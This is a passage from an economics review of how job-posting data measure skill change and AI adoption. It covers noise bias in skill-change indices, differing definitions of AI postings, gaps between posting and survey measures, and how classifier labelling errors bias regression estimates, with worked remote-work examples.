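Wang and colleagues report no check of the task lists or exposure labels by human readers. They averaged their ratings by occupation and found a high correlation with an established set of occupation scores, which is some reassurance about the rating of broad kinds of work. But as the Danish data showed, agreement between occupation averages is little evidence of accuracy on differences within occupations, and the changes in text are all differences of that kind. Reading a few hundred postings from 2021 and 2025 in the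 same cells would be a more relevant test.

Even with accurate ratings, it would be unclear why a task had disappeared from postings. If "draft customer emails" disappears from postings for office staff, AI may be writing the emails, or staff may be writing them with AI and employers may no longer think the task worth mentioning. In the second case, people do the task differently, but they still do it.

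Workplace evidence gives some support to the idea of redesign. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), whom Wang and colleagues cite, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records. Workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, but the effects on workers' earnings and hours were close to zero. These findings make it plausible that some of the rewritten text describes real changes, but they cannot show how much.

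### An index of skill change and its bias

Wang and colleagues' measure captures only changes that affect exposure to AI, and increases in some tasks can cancel out decreases in others. Deming and Noray wanted to measure all changes in the skills that employers ask for. For each occupation, they calculated the share of postings that listed each skill in 2007 and in 2019, and added up the differences regardless of sign:

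skill change = Σ |share of postings in 2019 − share of postings in 2007|

Skill change in an occupation can be measured by adding up the absolute changes in each skill's share of postings. If one skill rises from 10 to 25 percent of postings and another falls from 30 to 20 percent, they add 0.15 and 0.10 to the score. Deming and Noray applied this measure to 15,003 skills and 22.7 million Burning Glass postings. The average score was 3.01, with computer occupations at 4.8, primary and secondary school teachers at 1.6, and motor vehicle operators at 1.3.

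The index is too high whenever the number of postings is limited, because chance differences in either direction add to it. Suppose an occupation has 100 postings in each year and 200 skills, and employers ask for each skill 10 percent of the time in both years. The true index is zero, but the measured share of each skill varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and an average absolute size of about 0.8 times that, or 3.4 points. Over 200 skills, this adds up to an index of 200 × 0.034 = 6.8, well above that of the computer occupations.

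The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of postings. With 10,000 postings a year instead of 100, it would be about 0.7. Deming and Noray's largest occupations have far more than that, so the gap between computer occupations and drivers is unlikely to be noise. Estimates for smaller occupations are less reliable. About 80 percent of the postings come from 2019, so the smaller 2007 sample causes most of the noise. An occupation with 10,000 postings in total would have around 2,000 from 2007.

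Noise also adds more to the index when an occupation's skills are more varied. Postings in the data list nine skills on average. If those nine come from a pool of 90 equally common skills, noise adds about 0.5 to the occupation's index, compared with about 1.8 for a pool of 900. An occupation whose employers ask for a wide variety of skills would therefore seem to change faster. Deming and Noray included occupations with fewer than 10,000 postings in their analysis, and left them out of their published table of detailed occupations only to keep it readable.

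A researcher can estimate the bias by pooling the postings from both years, randomly relabelling them as 2007 or 2019 and recalculating the index. The recalculated index shows how much change chance alone produces. It is better used as a minimum that an occupation's original index must clearly exceed. Subtracting it from the original index would overcorrect, because noise adds little to the measured change in a skill whose share really changed a lot.

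Longer postings also raise the index. Deming and Noray multiply it by the ratio of total skills in 2007 to total skills in 2019, which only partly corrects for this. Suppose postings list 10.8 skills on average in 2019, up from 9 in 2007, because every skill has become 20 percent more common. The differences then sum to 1.8, and multiplying by 9/10.8 reduces this to 1.5, although the relative importance of the skills has not changed. Dividing each year's shares by that year's average number of skills before taking the differences would give zero.

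Deming and Noray also used a stricter measure, counting postings that asked for new skills, defined as skills that were absent in 2007 or had become at least 20 times more frequent by 2019. They found that about 29 percent of postings in 2019 asked for at least one new skill, after controlling for the number of skills listed and comparing postings by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 percent did.

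Neither measure is specific to automation. Software accounted for about a third of the turnover, and the skills that faded include Adobe Flash and QuarkXPress, a page-layout program. People still build websites and lay out pages, but with other tools. Print advertising, another fading skill, is closer to a case where technology removed the work itself. A researcher studying automation would have to sort the vanished skills by hand into those whose tasks disappeared and those whose tools changed.

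The index also treats all skills as equally different. Tong, Wu and Evans (2021), in *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, argue that this exaggerates change in technical occupations, where employers list many skills and often replace one skill with a similar one. A programmer who knows several languages can learn another fairly easily. Computer programmers scored 7.5 under the Deming–Noray method, while food batchmakers, who operate equipment that mixes ingredients, scored 2.7.

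Tong and colleagues represented each skill as a vector, placing skills that often appear in the same postings close together. They then averaged the vectors of an occupation's most common skills and measured how far this average moved between 2010 and 2018. The ranking reversed, with food batchmakers moving 0.082 and programmers 0.017. They found that pairs of postings further apart by this measure tended to differ more in required education, though the correlation was only 0.15.

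Sampling noise also affects this measure. Employers list fewer skills for low-skilled occupations, so the average moves further when one skill enters or leaves the list of common ones. Tong and colleagues included occupations with as few as 100 postings a year, where a few postings can change whether a skill makes the list. They reached the same conclusion when they included all skills or weighted them by frequency, both of which make the measure less sensitive to such cases. The random relabelling described above would show how much of the remaining difference between low- and high-skilled occupations is noise.

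## AI skills in postings as a measure of AI adoption

AI exposure reflects what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer uses it. To measure actual use, economists usually calculate the share of postings that contain at least one term from a list of AI terms. Many also class a firm as an adopter if it has published at least one such posting. The method is quick and cheap, and unlike most surveys it gives figures for single firms and small towns. But the reported shares for the United States in 2025 range from 1.1 to 4.2 percent.

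### What counts as an AI posting

The best-known series on AI job postings comes from Lightcast and appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Lightcast has identified over 350 AI skills and counts a posting with any one of them as an AI job, according to *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (Magrini, 2025). By this rule, 2.56 percent of US postings in 2025 were for AI jobs.

O'Kane's *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* includes an earlier version of Lightcast's list of AI skills. Most entries are unsurprising, such as computer vision and prompt engineering, but the list also includes interactive kiosks, screen readers and cluster analysis, a standard statistical method. A posting for a shop assistant who helps customers at a kiosk could therefore count as an AI job.

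Indeed's researchers also count a posting as AI-related if it contains just one term, but use their own keywords, which include "data science" as well as "machine learning" and "large language models". Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found such terms in 4.2 percent of US postings in December 2025. The share had reached 5.4 percent by April 2026, according to its *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026).

The lowest figure, about 1 percent, comes from a project that the University of Maryland runs with LinkUp, which collects postings from employers' own websites. The university's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that AI jobs rose from 0.28 percent of US postings in 2022 to 1.13 percent in 2025. The project counts a posting only if a language model trained for the purpose decides that the job itself requires AI skills, so a mention of AI is not enough.

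| Source | What makes a posting count | Share of US postings |
|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | A language model judges that the job requires AI skills | 1.13% (2025) |
| Lightcast | At least one AI skill from its taxonomy | 2.56% (2025) |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | At least one AI keyword | 4.2% (December 2025) |

The Maryland researchers blame keyword lists for part of the gap. University of Maryland's *UMD-LinkUp AI Maps Transforms AI Job Tracking with Groundbreaking Approach* (2024) reports false positives of up to 70 percent in earlier keyword studies and accuracy of over 90 percent for its own model. Accuracy is a weak test for something this rare, because a program that labelled no postings as AI jobs would be right about 99 percent of the time. If the model wrongly labelled just 1 percent of non-AI postings, those errors would produce most of Maryland's 1.13 percent share even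 if no employer wanted AI skills. The project would need to publish precision and recall to show that its figure is the best of the three.

Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026), in *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, built their list of AI skills from the postings themselves. They merged the keywords from seven earlier sources into 590 terms and searched 32.12 million NLx postings from 2024 and 2025. The search returned 5.58 million sentences, including false matches about welding, because "torch" is also the name of a machine learning library. To reduce false matches, the researchers kept only sentences from postings with three or more matches, which left 251,000, or 4.5 percent. A program then grouped similar sentences, and a language model named each group. The researchers repeated these two steps on the names to form broader groups.

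They set out to build a taxonomy, not to estimate how many postings ask for AI, but their filtering shows how much such an estimate would depend on the cut-off. Requiring three matches removes the welders, but also an office job whose posting asks once for experience with ChatGPT. The taxonomies were only moderately good at recognising AI sentences in new postings. The best of the twelve built from NLx data had an average F1 of 0.71 across the two classes, AI sentences and all others, while a program that labelled nothing as AI would score nearly 0.5.

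Skill lists also change from year to year. Lightcast added 24 skills and a cluster for AI agents for the 2026 edition of the AI Index (*The Stanford AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Estimates for past years change too. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) put the US share for 2024 at about 1.8 percent. Its *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the 2025 share 55 percent above the previous year's, which implies about 1.6 percent for 2024. Combining the two editions would give growth of about 42 percent instead of 55.

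### Machine learning, ChatGPT and company descriptions

Before 2022, most AI terms in postings described the work of specialists who built statistical models. On Indeed, the share of postings with AI terms rose until early 2022 as demand for those specialists grew, then fell, and began to rise again in mid-2023 as employers started to mention generative AI. A researcher who used a keyword list from 2020 would have missed much of the second rise, and one who searched only for "ChatGPT" would have missed the first entirely.

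The choice of terms matters just as much within a single year. Lightcast's machine learning skills appeared in 0.99 percent of US postings in 2025 and its generative AI skills in 0.41 percent. ChatGPT appeared in 14,376 postings, or about 0.04 percent. Employers rarely name a particular product. Of the postings with AI terms that Indeed Hiring Lab analysed, 74 percent used the word "AI" and 2 percent mentioned ChatGPT.

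The label on a group of skills can be misleading. According to Lightcast, the share of US postings asking for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 0.06 percent in 2024 to 0.23 percent in 2025. But Stanford HAI's breakdown of this cluster includes ChatGPT, chatbots and conversational AI, which together accounted for up to 61 percent of the cluster's postings in 2024 and up to 30 percent in 2025. Demand for agents in the narrower sense was therefore smaller than Lightcast's figures in both years, but it grew faster.

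O'Kane points out that Lightcast's method counts both people who build AI and people who use it. A software engineer who trains models and a curriculum writer who checks copy with ChatGPT each count as one AI job. The method works for counting jobs that involve AI in any way, but it is a poor guide for a college deciding how many machine learning engineers to train.

Many postings that mention AI don't involve it in the job at all. Indeed's researchers examined the words around AI terms in several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025. A program sorted the postings into themes, and the researchers merged these into categories:

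| How the posting refers to AI | Share of postings with AI terms |
|---|---|
| Building AI or using it directly | 52% |
| AI tools for recruiting | 14% |
| Matching lorry drivers with loads | 1% |
| Systems design and AI-powered services | about 8% |
| No clear context | about 25% |

In job postings for food preparation, 95 percent of AI mentions concerned recruiting, often because a restaurant sent applicants to an automated hiring service. For nurses and medical technicians, the figure was about 70 percent. A chart of AI postings by occupation would make it look as if kitchens had started using AI, when the change was in recruiting.

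The postings without clear context contain phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, told Axios that many employers don't know what they want to do with AI (*The labor market's surprising bright spot*, 2026). If the proportions from 2024–25 still held in December 2025, about 2.2 percent of all postings on Indeed, rather than 4.2 percent, were for people who would build AI or use it directly. This correction is rough because the program put each posting in only one category, and some vague postings must be for jobs that do use AI.

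O'Kane describes one remedy, which is to divide AI skills into generic and specific ones and count a posting only if it lists a specific one. A posting that lists only "familiarity with AI" would not count. This raises precision for specialist jobs, but it misses postings for marketing assistants who use AI every day and whose employers have no more specific term for it.

### From AI postings to AI-using firms

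The share of US firms with at least one AI posting rose from about 2 percent in 2018 to 5.7 percent in November 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The share was 1.3 percent among the third of firms with the fewest postings, 11.1 percent among the third with the most, and 49.9 percent among the top 1 percent.

Part of that difference arises because a firm with more postings has more chances of counting as an adopter. Suppose that no firm uses AI and that a program wrongly labels 0.5 percent of postings, at random. A firm with 5 postings would then have a 2.5 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 postings would have a 92 percent chance. Surveys also find that large firms use AI more, but the one-posting rule exaggerates how much more. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of postings from every firm.

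Indeed also reports that AI terms appeared in 41 percent of the average adopter's postings in late 2025. This figure has the opposite problem, because small firms can pull the average up. A firm whose only posting mentions AI automatically scores 100 percent.

### Why surveys find more AI use

Surveys of firms and workers give much higher estimates of AI adoption than job postings do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three of these surveys for late 2025. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, the Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior managers.

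| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | US postings with an AI skill | 2.6% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Firms with at least one AI posting | 5.7% |
| Census Bureau survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

The Census Bureau's figure has since risen a little. It stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026 (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (TechInformed, 2026).

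Measures of AI adoption would differ widely even if every source were perfectly accurate. For example, an economy might have ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and 70 of its workers use it. The large firm publishes 20 postings, two of which mention AI, and the small firms publish 10 between them, none of which do. In this economy, 10 percent of firms use AI, 70 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it, 23 percent of workers use it themselves, and 7 percent of postings mention it. The gap between 1 or 2 percent of postings and 41 percent of workers is mostly of this kind, because the first figure measures the skills employers name when they hire and the second measures what people already in work do.

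Indeed's 5.7 percent and the Census Bureau's 18 percent are both shares of firms, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Even if every firm that Indeed counts uses AI, the posting measure finds less than a third of the firms that do. The true share is probably lower, because Indeed's firms are likely to be larger than average and larger firms use AI more. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, and many of them rarely advertise jobs. Indeed's researchers attribute the gap partly to AI features in everyday software, which a firm can use without hiring anyone for them. A study of specialist hiring can leave such firms out because it measures something different, but a study that uses postings to identify AI "adopters" would wrongly class most firms that use AI as firms that don't.

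The estimates of 1.1, 2.6 and 4.2 percent of postings differ partly because the projects measure different concepts, such as AI specialists or any mention of AI, and partly because of coding errors such as the kiosk and the welding torch. The three projects also collect postings from different websites. Nobody has applied all three definitions to the same postings, a test that would separate the effect of the definitions from that of the data.

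Survey figures contain errors too. In late 2025, about 10 or 11 percent of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. The figures differ because some workers use AI without a formal decision by the firm.

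Allen suggests that firm size and weighting explain much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent, since large firms employ most workers and use AI most. But weighting seems to explain less than that, because the share rose only to 32 percent when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment. The remaining 46 points must come from other differences, such as who answers, how the question is worded and which firms take part. Allen also notes that managers may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

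### The Census Bureau's change of wording

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured use jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. The new wording caused the jump, because firms that used AI for marketing or accounting could now answer yes.

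European data suggest how much AI use the old wording missed. The EU's survey asks firms about eight AI technologies and lets them report any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production and 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. The share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it for production. From this ratio, the St. Louis Fed economists estimated that the 7 percent found in the United States in early 2025 would have been 34 percent under a European-style question. The new American question yielded half that share, perhaps because respondents recall more uses when they see a list of eight technologies than when they answer a general question.

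The change affected some industries more than others. Allen reports a rise of 10.6 points, or 47 percent, in professional services, and of 7.5 points, or 159 percent, in manufacturing. Researchers therefore cannot join the old and new series by multiplying the old one by a single number. Changes to a keyword list are easier to handle because researchers can apply the new list to old postings, whereas they cannot go back to 2024 and ask firms a new question.

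### AI postings and the demand for other workers

Economists used AI postings to study jobs well before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used postings to test whether workplaces whose tasks suited AI hired AI specialists and then advertised fewer other jobs. O'Kane reports that they found rapid growth in AI-related jobs, driven by firms whose workers did such tasks. According to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), the study also found that these workplaces reduced hiring for non-AI positions, but that exposure to AI was unrelated to total employment or wages across industries and occupations. AI postings were probably a better sign of adoption then than they are now, because a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire people who could build it.

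Liu and Webber, in a note from the Federal Reserve, paired Lightcast postings with the Census survey to look for a similar effect since ChatGPT. They used data from September 2023 to November 2025 and stopped there because of the new wording. Their model is

log(new postings)ᵢₜ = α + β × adoptionᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ + γXᵢ + month effects + error

where *i* is an industry or firm, *t* is the month and *k* is a delay of 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. The month effects remove anything that hits the whole economy at once, such as a change in interest rates. For 72 industries, adoption is the share of firms in the Census survey that used AI or planned to. For about 1.05 million individual firms, it is the share of the firm's own earlier postings that asked for AI or machine learning, and the model compares each firm with itself over time.

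Liu and Webber found no sign that adoption reduced postings. Seven of the eight industry-level estimates were positive, though only one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Firm-level estimates fell from 0.082 after one month to zero after twelve. Because AI accounted for only 1.6 percent of the average firm's postings, 0.082 would mean an increase of about 0.13 percent. They treat this as no effect and think even the small increase reflects the kind of firm that invests in AI.

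The industry estimates are much less precise. For firms that already used AI, the estimate after six months was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.19, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to +0.34. With a tenth of firms using AI, this interval corresponds to a change in postings between a 4 percent fall and a 3 percent rise. The result is good evidence against a collapse in hiring but only weak evidence against a modest decline.

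The firm-level estimates are precise but leave out many firms that use AI. In 2025, 5.5 percent of firms had an AI posting, while 10 percent of firms in the Census survey reported using AI under the old, narrow question. A firm that bought an AI service to answer customers and stopped recruiting call-centre staff would count as a non-adopter, so its cuts could not lower the estimate. The logarithm is also undefined for a month with no postings. The sample averages about seven months per firm out of a possible 27, so months in which a firm stopped advertising are probably missing. Liu and Webber report similar results using the raw number of postings, but this would solve the problem only if they counted the empty months as zeros.

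They also studied total postings, so a rise in one occupation could offset a fall in another. Their conclusion has some independent support from Bonney and colleagues' survey, in which only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

### When AI mentions are a fair proxy

AI terms in postings are a reasonable measure of specialist hiring, because an employer who needs a machine learning engineer has to say so, in words specific enough for a program to recognise. In December 2025, 45 percent of Indeed's data and analytics postings mentioned AI, compared with 15 percent in marketing and 6 percent in accounting, which is the order one would expect. The share of postings that mention AI can still mislead if total hiring falls, so counts are worth reporting too. At the end of 2025, there were about 45 percent more tech postings mentioning AI than in February 2020, but 34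 percent fewer tech postings overall.

The sector figures from the AI Index and Allen show which aspects of general AI use postings capture and which they miss. The two survey figures for manufacturing are calculated from the growth rates Allen reports.

| Sector | Postings with an AI skill, 2025 | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 6.5% | 33% | 62% |
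| Finance | 5.3% | 30% | 63% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | about 12% | about 40% |

Posting shares rank the sectors in the same order as the Census survey but misstate the gaps between them. Manufacturing is close behind finance in AI postings but far behind it in AI use. One likely reason is that large manufacturers hire engineers for robotics and self-driving vehicles, while banks and insurers can rely more on tools they buy. Multiplying posting shares by five would come close to the survey figure for professional services but give nearly double the survey figure for manufacturing.

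Postings are least informative where a firm adopts AI without recruiting for it. A plumbing supplier whose accounting software starts to match invoices automatically has no reason to mention AI when it next advertises for a bookkeeper. Magrini notes that firms may also retrain their existing staff, and that some employers may already think AI skills are too common to mention. If more employers come to think so, the share of postings that mention AI could fall while use at work keeps rising, as probably happened with email. Researchers who want to track adoption by firms or workers will also need to survey them with the same question every year.

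## How coding errors bias regression estimates

Most economists who label job postings by skill use the labels in a regression rather than only counting them. Liu and Webber, for example, related firms' shares of AI postings to their later hiring. The label may be a variable that explains pay or hiring, or an outcome changed by a recession or a new technology. Coding errors can bias the estimate in both cases, even when a program codes 98 percent of postings correctly.

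### Errors in a label that explains pay

One program with about that accuracy detects remote work. Remote work is not a skill, but the program codes it from the text of postings in the same way, so the same arithmetic applies. Hansen and colleagues had three people label each of 10,000 paragraphs from Lightcast postings, and trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 5,950 of them. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on the other 4,050. The model found 1,099 of the 1,133 paragraphs that people had labelled as remote, a recall of 97 percent, and wrongly labelled 39 of the other 2,917 as remote, a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent. Overall, 98.2 percent of its labels were right.

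In that test, 28 percent of the paragraphs were about remote work. If only 2 percent of postings were for remote jobs, a program with the same error rates would still label more than 98 percent of all postings correctly, but 40 percent of the jobs it labelled as remote would be on site.

Now suppose a researcher wants to know how much more employers pay for a skill. Let β be the true difference in pay between postings that ask for it and postings that don't. Let *P* be the program's precision and *Q* the share of unlabelled postings that really ask for the skill. If the coding errors are unrelated to pay, labelled postings pay *a* + β*P* on average and unlabelled ones *a* + β*Q*, where *a* is average pay without the skill. The regression estimates the difference:

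estimate = β × (*P* − *Q*)

If 200 of 10,000 postings ask for the skill, a program with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent labels 160 of those 200 and 98 of the other 9,800. *P*, the share of labeled postings that ask for the skill, is 160 of 258, or 62.0 percent. *Q*, the share of unlabeled postings that ask for it, is 40 of 9,742, or 0.4 percent. The regression recovers about 62 percent of the true effect, so a pay premium of 10 percent would appear as 6.2 percent, even though the program classifies 98.6 percent of the postings correctly.

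The loss depends heavily on how common the skill is, even if the error rates stay the same:

| Postings that ask for the skill | *P* | *Q* | Share of the effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.04% | 14% |
| 2% | 62.0% | 0.4% | 62% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 2.2% | 88% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 16.8% | 82% |

False positives cause most of the bias when a skill is rare, because they come from the many postings that don't ask for it and are counted among the few that do. When half of all postings ask for the skill, false negatives cause most of the bias.

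An estimate can therefore change over time even if the coding program and the skill's value in the labour market stay the same. If the share of postings in which employers ask for the skill rises from 2 to 4 percent, the share of the effect that the regression recovers rises from 62 to 76 percent. A constant premium of 10 percent would then appear to grow from 6.2 to 7.6 percent, and a researcher might conclude that employers had come to value the skill more.

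### Changes within a job and averages across a firm

Economists often prefer to follow the same job over time because this removes lasting differences between employers, but it also makes the bias from coding errors worse. Suppose employers advertise the same 10,000 jobs in two years. Of these, 150 ask for the skill in both years, 50 only in the second, 50 only in the first, and 9,750 in neither. With the error rates above, and errors that are independent between the years, about 160 jobs will appear to gain the skill, but only 40 of them really do. A regression of changes in pay on changes in the label would recover about 25 percent of the true effect, compared with 62 percent in a single year. The bias is smaller for employers who repost identical text, because the program makes the same mistake both times and they cancel out.

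When a study averages many postings per firm, random coding errors even out, and the measured-share formula applies to each firm. With a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a firm whose true share is 10 points higher than another's has a measured share only 7.9 points higher. The difference in pay between the two firms is unchanged, so the estimated effect of each point on pay is 27 percent too large.

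With few postings per firm, the bias goes the other way, even if the program codes every posting correctly. Four postings are a small sample of what a firm usually asks for. Battaglia and colleagues derive the result for an index of newspaper articles, and it carries over to postings. The share of the effect that survives is

*V* / (*V* + E[1/*C*] × E[θ(1 − θ)])

where θ is the share of postings in which a firm asks for the skill in the long run, *V* is the variance of θ across firms, *C* is a firm's number of postings and E[ ] is an average over firms. Suppose θ averages 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 postings per firm, 93 percent of the effect survives, and with 10 postings, 56 percent. If half of the firms have 2 postings and half have 198, the average is still 100, but only 33 percent survives, because the formula uses the average of 1/*C* and the tiny firms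 dominate it. Giving firms with more postings more weight reduces the loss.

### Errors in a label that is the outcome

A researcher may instead ask whether firms that buy new software start to ask for a skill. If the program's recall, *r*, and false-positive rate, *f*, are the same in both groups of firms, then

measured difference = (*r* − *f*) × true difference

With a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the estimated difference is 79 percent of the true difference, whether the skill is rare or common. Following the same firms over time does not increase this bias.

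The greater danger is that the error rates differ between the two groups. Suppose that 2 percent of postings ask for the skill at every firm, before and after the software arrives. The firms that buy it also begin to write longer postings, which raises their false-positive rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. Their measured share rises from 2.58 to 3.07 percent, while it stays at 2.58 percent elsewhere. A comparison of the two groups would suggest that the software raised demand for the skill by 19 percent. Controlling for lasting differences between firms would not help, because the error rate changed when the software arrived. Reading 300 postings labelled as asking for the skill from each group would probably reveal the problem, because precision would be 52 percent among the software buyers and 62 percent elsewhere. A program with lower recall on AI-drafted text would also create a false effect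 at firms that draft with AI.

### Why more postings do not help

Coding errors shift an estimate by about the same amount whether a researcher codes a thousand postings or a million, but the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. Battaglia and colleagues prove that when errors are few, the usual confidence interval has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. This differs from economists' usual concern about variables estimated in an earlier step, which is that the standard errors are too small.

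In one of their simulations, the true effect was 2, and 54 percent of 25,000 observations belonged to the labelled category. The program got 1.2 percent of the labels wrong. By the formula above, such errors lower the estimate only to about 1.95. But the 95 percent confidence interval extended only about 0.03 on either side, so it contained the true value in only about 5 percent of runs. A regression on 1,000 observations that people had labelled correctly gave an interval about five times as wide, which contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

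If *b* is the bias and SE the standard error, the chance that a 95 percent interval contains the true effect is

Φ(1.96 − *b*/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − *b*/SE)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives these results for the simulated data, at different sample sizes:

| Observations | Half-width of the interval | Chance that it contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 89% |
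| 5,000 | 0.06 | 67% |
| 25,000 | 0.03 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

Small coding errors matter less in Daly and colleagues' Danish wage regressions, which covered 2,750 workers, than in a study of millions of postings.

### Correcting the remote-work estimates

Battaglia and colleagues then used the remote-work labels for 1.27 million US postings from January 2022 that stated pay. For each detailed occupation, they regressed log pay on the label. Correction raised the average absolute size of the coefficients from 0.226 to 0.337. Only 17.3 percent of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected 95 percent intervals.

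Their method estimates the bias and subtracts it. With no control variables, it amounts to

corrected estimate = estimate × (1 + *F* / (π(1 − π)))

where π is the share of postings that the program labels and *F* is the share of all postings that are false positives. *F* is the only number that requires reading by hand. It may differ between occupations, so a rate measured on all postings together could be badly wrong for waiters or for accountants.

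The largest corrections come where remote work is rare. Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 postings at random from hotel and restaurant jobs in San Diego, read the 26 that the program had labelled as remote, and found that nine were not. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, used this error rate to correct the pay estimate from 16,315 such postings, of which the program had labelled 2.4 percent as remote. The estimated difference in log pay between remote and other jobs rose from 0.65 to 0.90. At 0.90, remote jobs pay about two and a half times as much, which can't be the value of working from home. The remote jobs are probably office jobs, and the others are in kitchens and hotels. With controls for broad occupation and full-time work, the correction raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.52.

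Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, reports that a later version of Battaglia and colleagues' paper gives the corrected figure without controls as 1.05 instead of 0.90. The difference probably arises because the formula above is an approximation for small errors. It multiplies the estimate by 1 + 0.384, whereas the exact version divides it by 1 − 0.384, which gives 1.05. The approximation corrects too little when a third of the labelled postings are wrong.

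Nobody read the 974 postings the program had not labelled. Christensen and colleagues assumed that missed remote jobs were as common as false positives, since they saw no reason to expect the program to over- or underpredict. When they doubled the number of misses, their preferred estimate rose only from 0.899 to 0.905, because a few misses make little difference to the average of a very large group. The effect is this small only if the missed jobs pay about the same as the remote jobs the program finds.

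### Missed jobs that pay more

Farahat studied 35,618 US postings on LinkedIn from 2023 and 2024 that stated pay. Employers had marked 4,787 of them (13.4 percent) as remote in a separate field. Qwen-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, read each title and description and decided whether the job was fully remote. It labelled 2,450 postings as fully remote but missed 2,637 of the 4,787 that employers had marked (55 percent), and the missed jobs paid more.

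A precision check would have found little wrong, because about 95 percent of the labelled postings were remote according to their text. But the estimated pay difference was 0.086 log points, or about 9 percent, compared with 0.150, or about 16 percent, using the employers' field. Both estimates compare postings within ten groups that are similar in industry, experience level and type of work. To find out which errors were responsible, Farahat removed them one kind at a time:

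| Remote label in the regression | Estimated difference in log pay |
|---|---|
| Employers' field | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false positives removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| Language model, same number of misses chosen at random | 0.128 |

The bias comes entirely from remote postings the model missed, and about two thirds of it comes from which ones it missed. Within the same group, missed remote postings paid about 8 log points more than the ones the model found. The model usually caught short postings that announced remote work at the top and often missed long ones that mentioned it once. It missed 45 percent of the shortest fifth of remote postings and 63 percent of the longest fifth, and longer postings paid more.

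A miss of this kind biases the estimate twice, because it lowers average pay among the labelled postings and raises it among the rest. Roughly,

estimate ≈ β × (*P* − *Q*) − miss rate × *d*

where *d* is how much more the missed postings pay than those the program found. Across all of Farahat's postings, *P* − *Q* is about 0.80, so this gives 0.80 × 0.150 − 0.55 × 0.08, or 0.076, which is close to the actual 0.086. In the group where remote work was most common, the estimate even had the wrong sign. Remote jobs paid 5 log points more than the others according to the employers' field, and 3.6 points less according to the model's labels.

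About half of the missed postings did not say where the work takes place, so no program could have found the answer in the text, but it was often in another field. Postings whose location was simply "United States" were remote 98.6 percent of the time. Labelling all of them as remote raised recall from 45 to 72 percent and the estimate from 0.086 to 0.124.

A correction based on 650 hand-read postings raised the estimate from 0.086 to 0.136 or 0.138, depending on how Farahat counted postings that did not specify whether the job was remote. The 95 percent interval around the larger figure, 0.082 to 0.188, includes the uncorrected estimate, so the hand-read sample alone is weak evidence that the uncorrected estimate was wrong. The field in which employers mark jobs as remote, which the correction did not use, is better evidence, but it has errors too. Of the postings that the model seemed to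 have labelled wrongly, 86 percent were remote according to their text, and the employer had failed to mark them.

DistilBERT had 97 percent recall on Lightcast paragraphs, but it found only 49 percent of the jobs that LinkedIn employers had marked as remote, and 54 percent of the postings it labelled as remote were not marked. This is partly because its training labels counted jobs with one day a week at home as remote. A correction based on error rates from a different dataset or definition can therefore be far off.

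### One coefficient for different jobs

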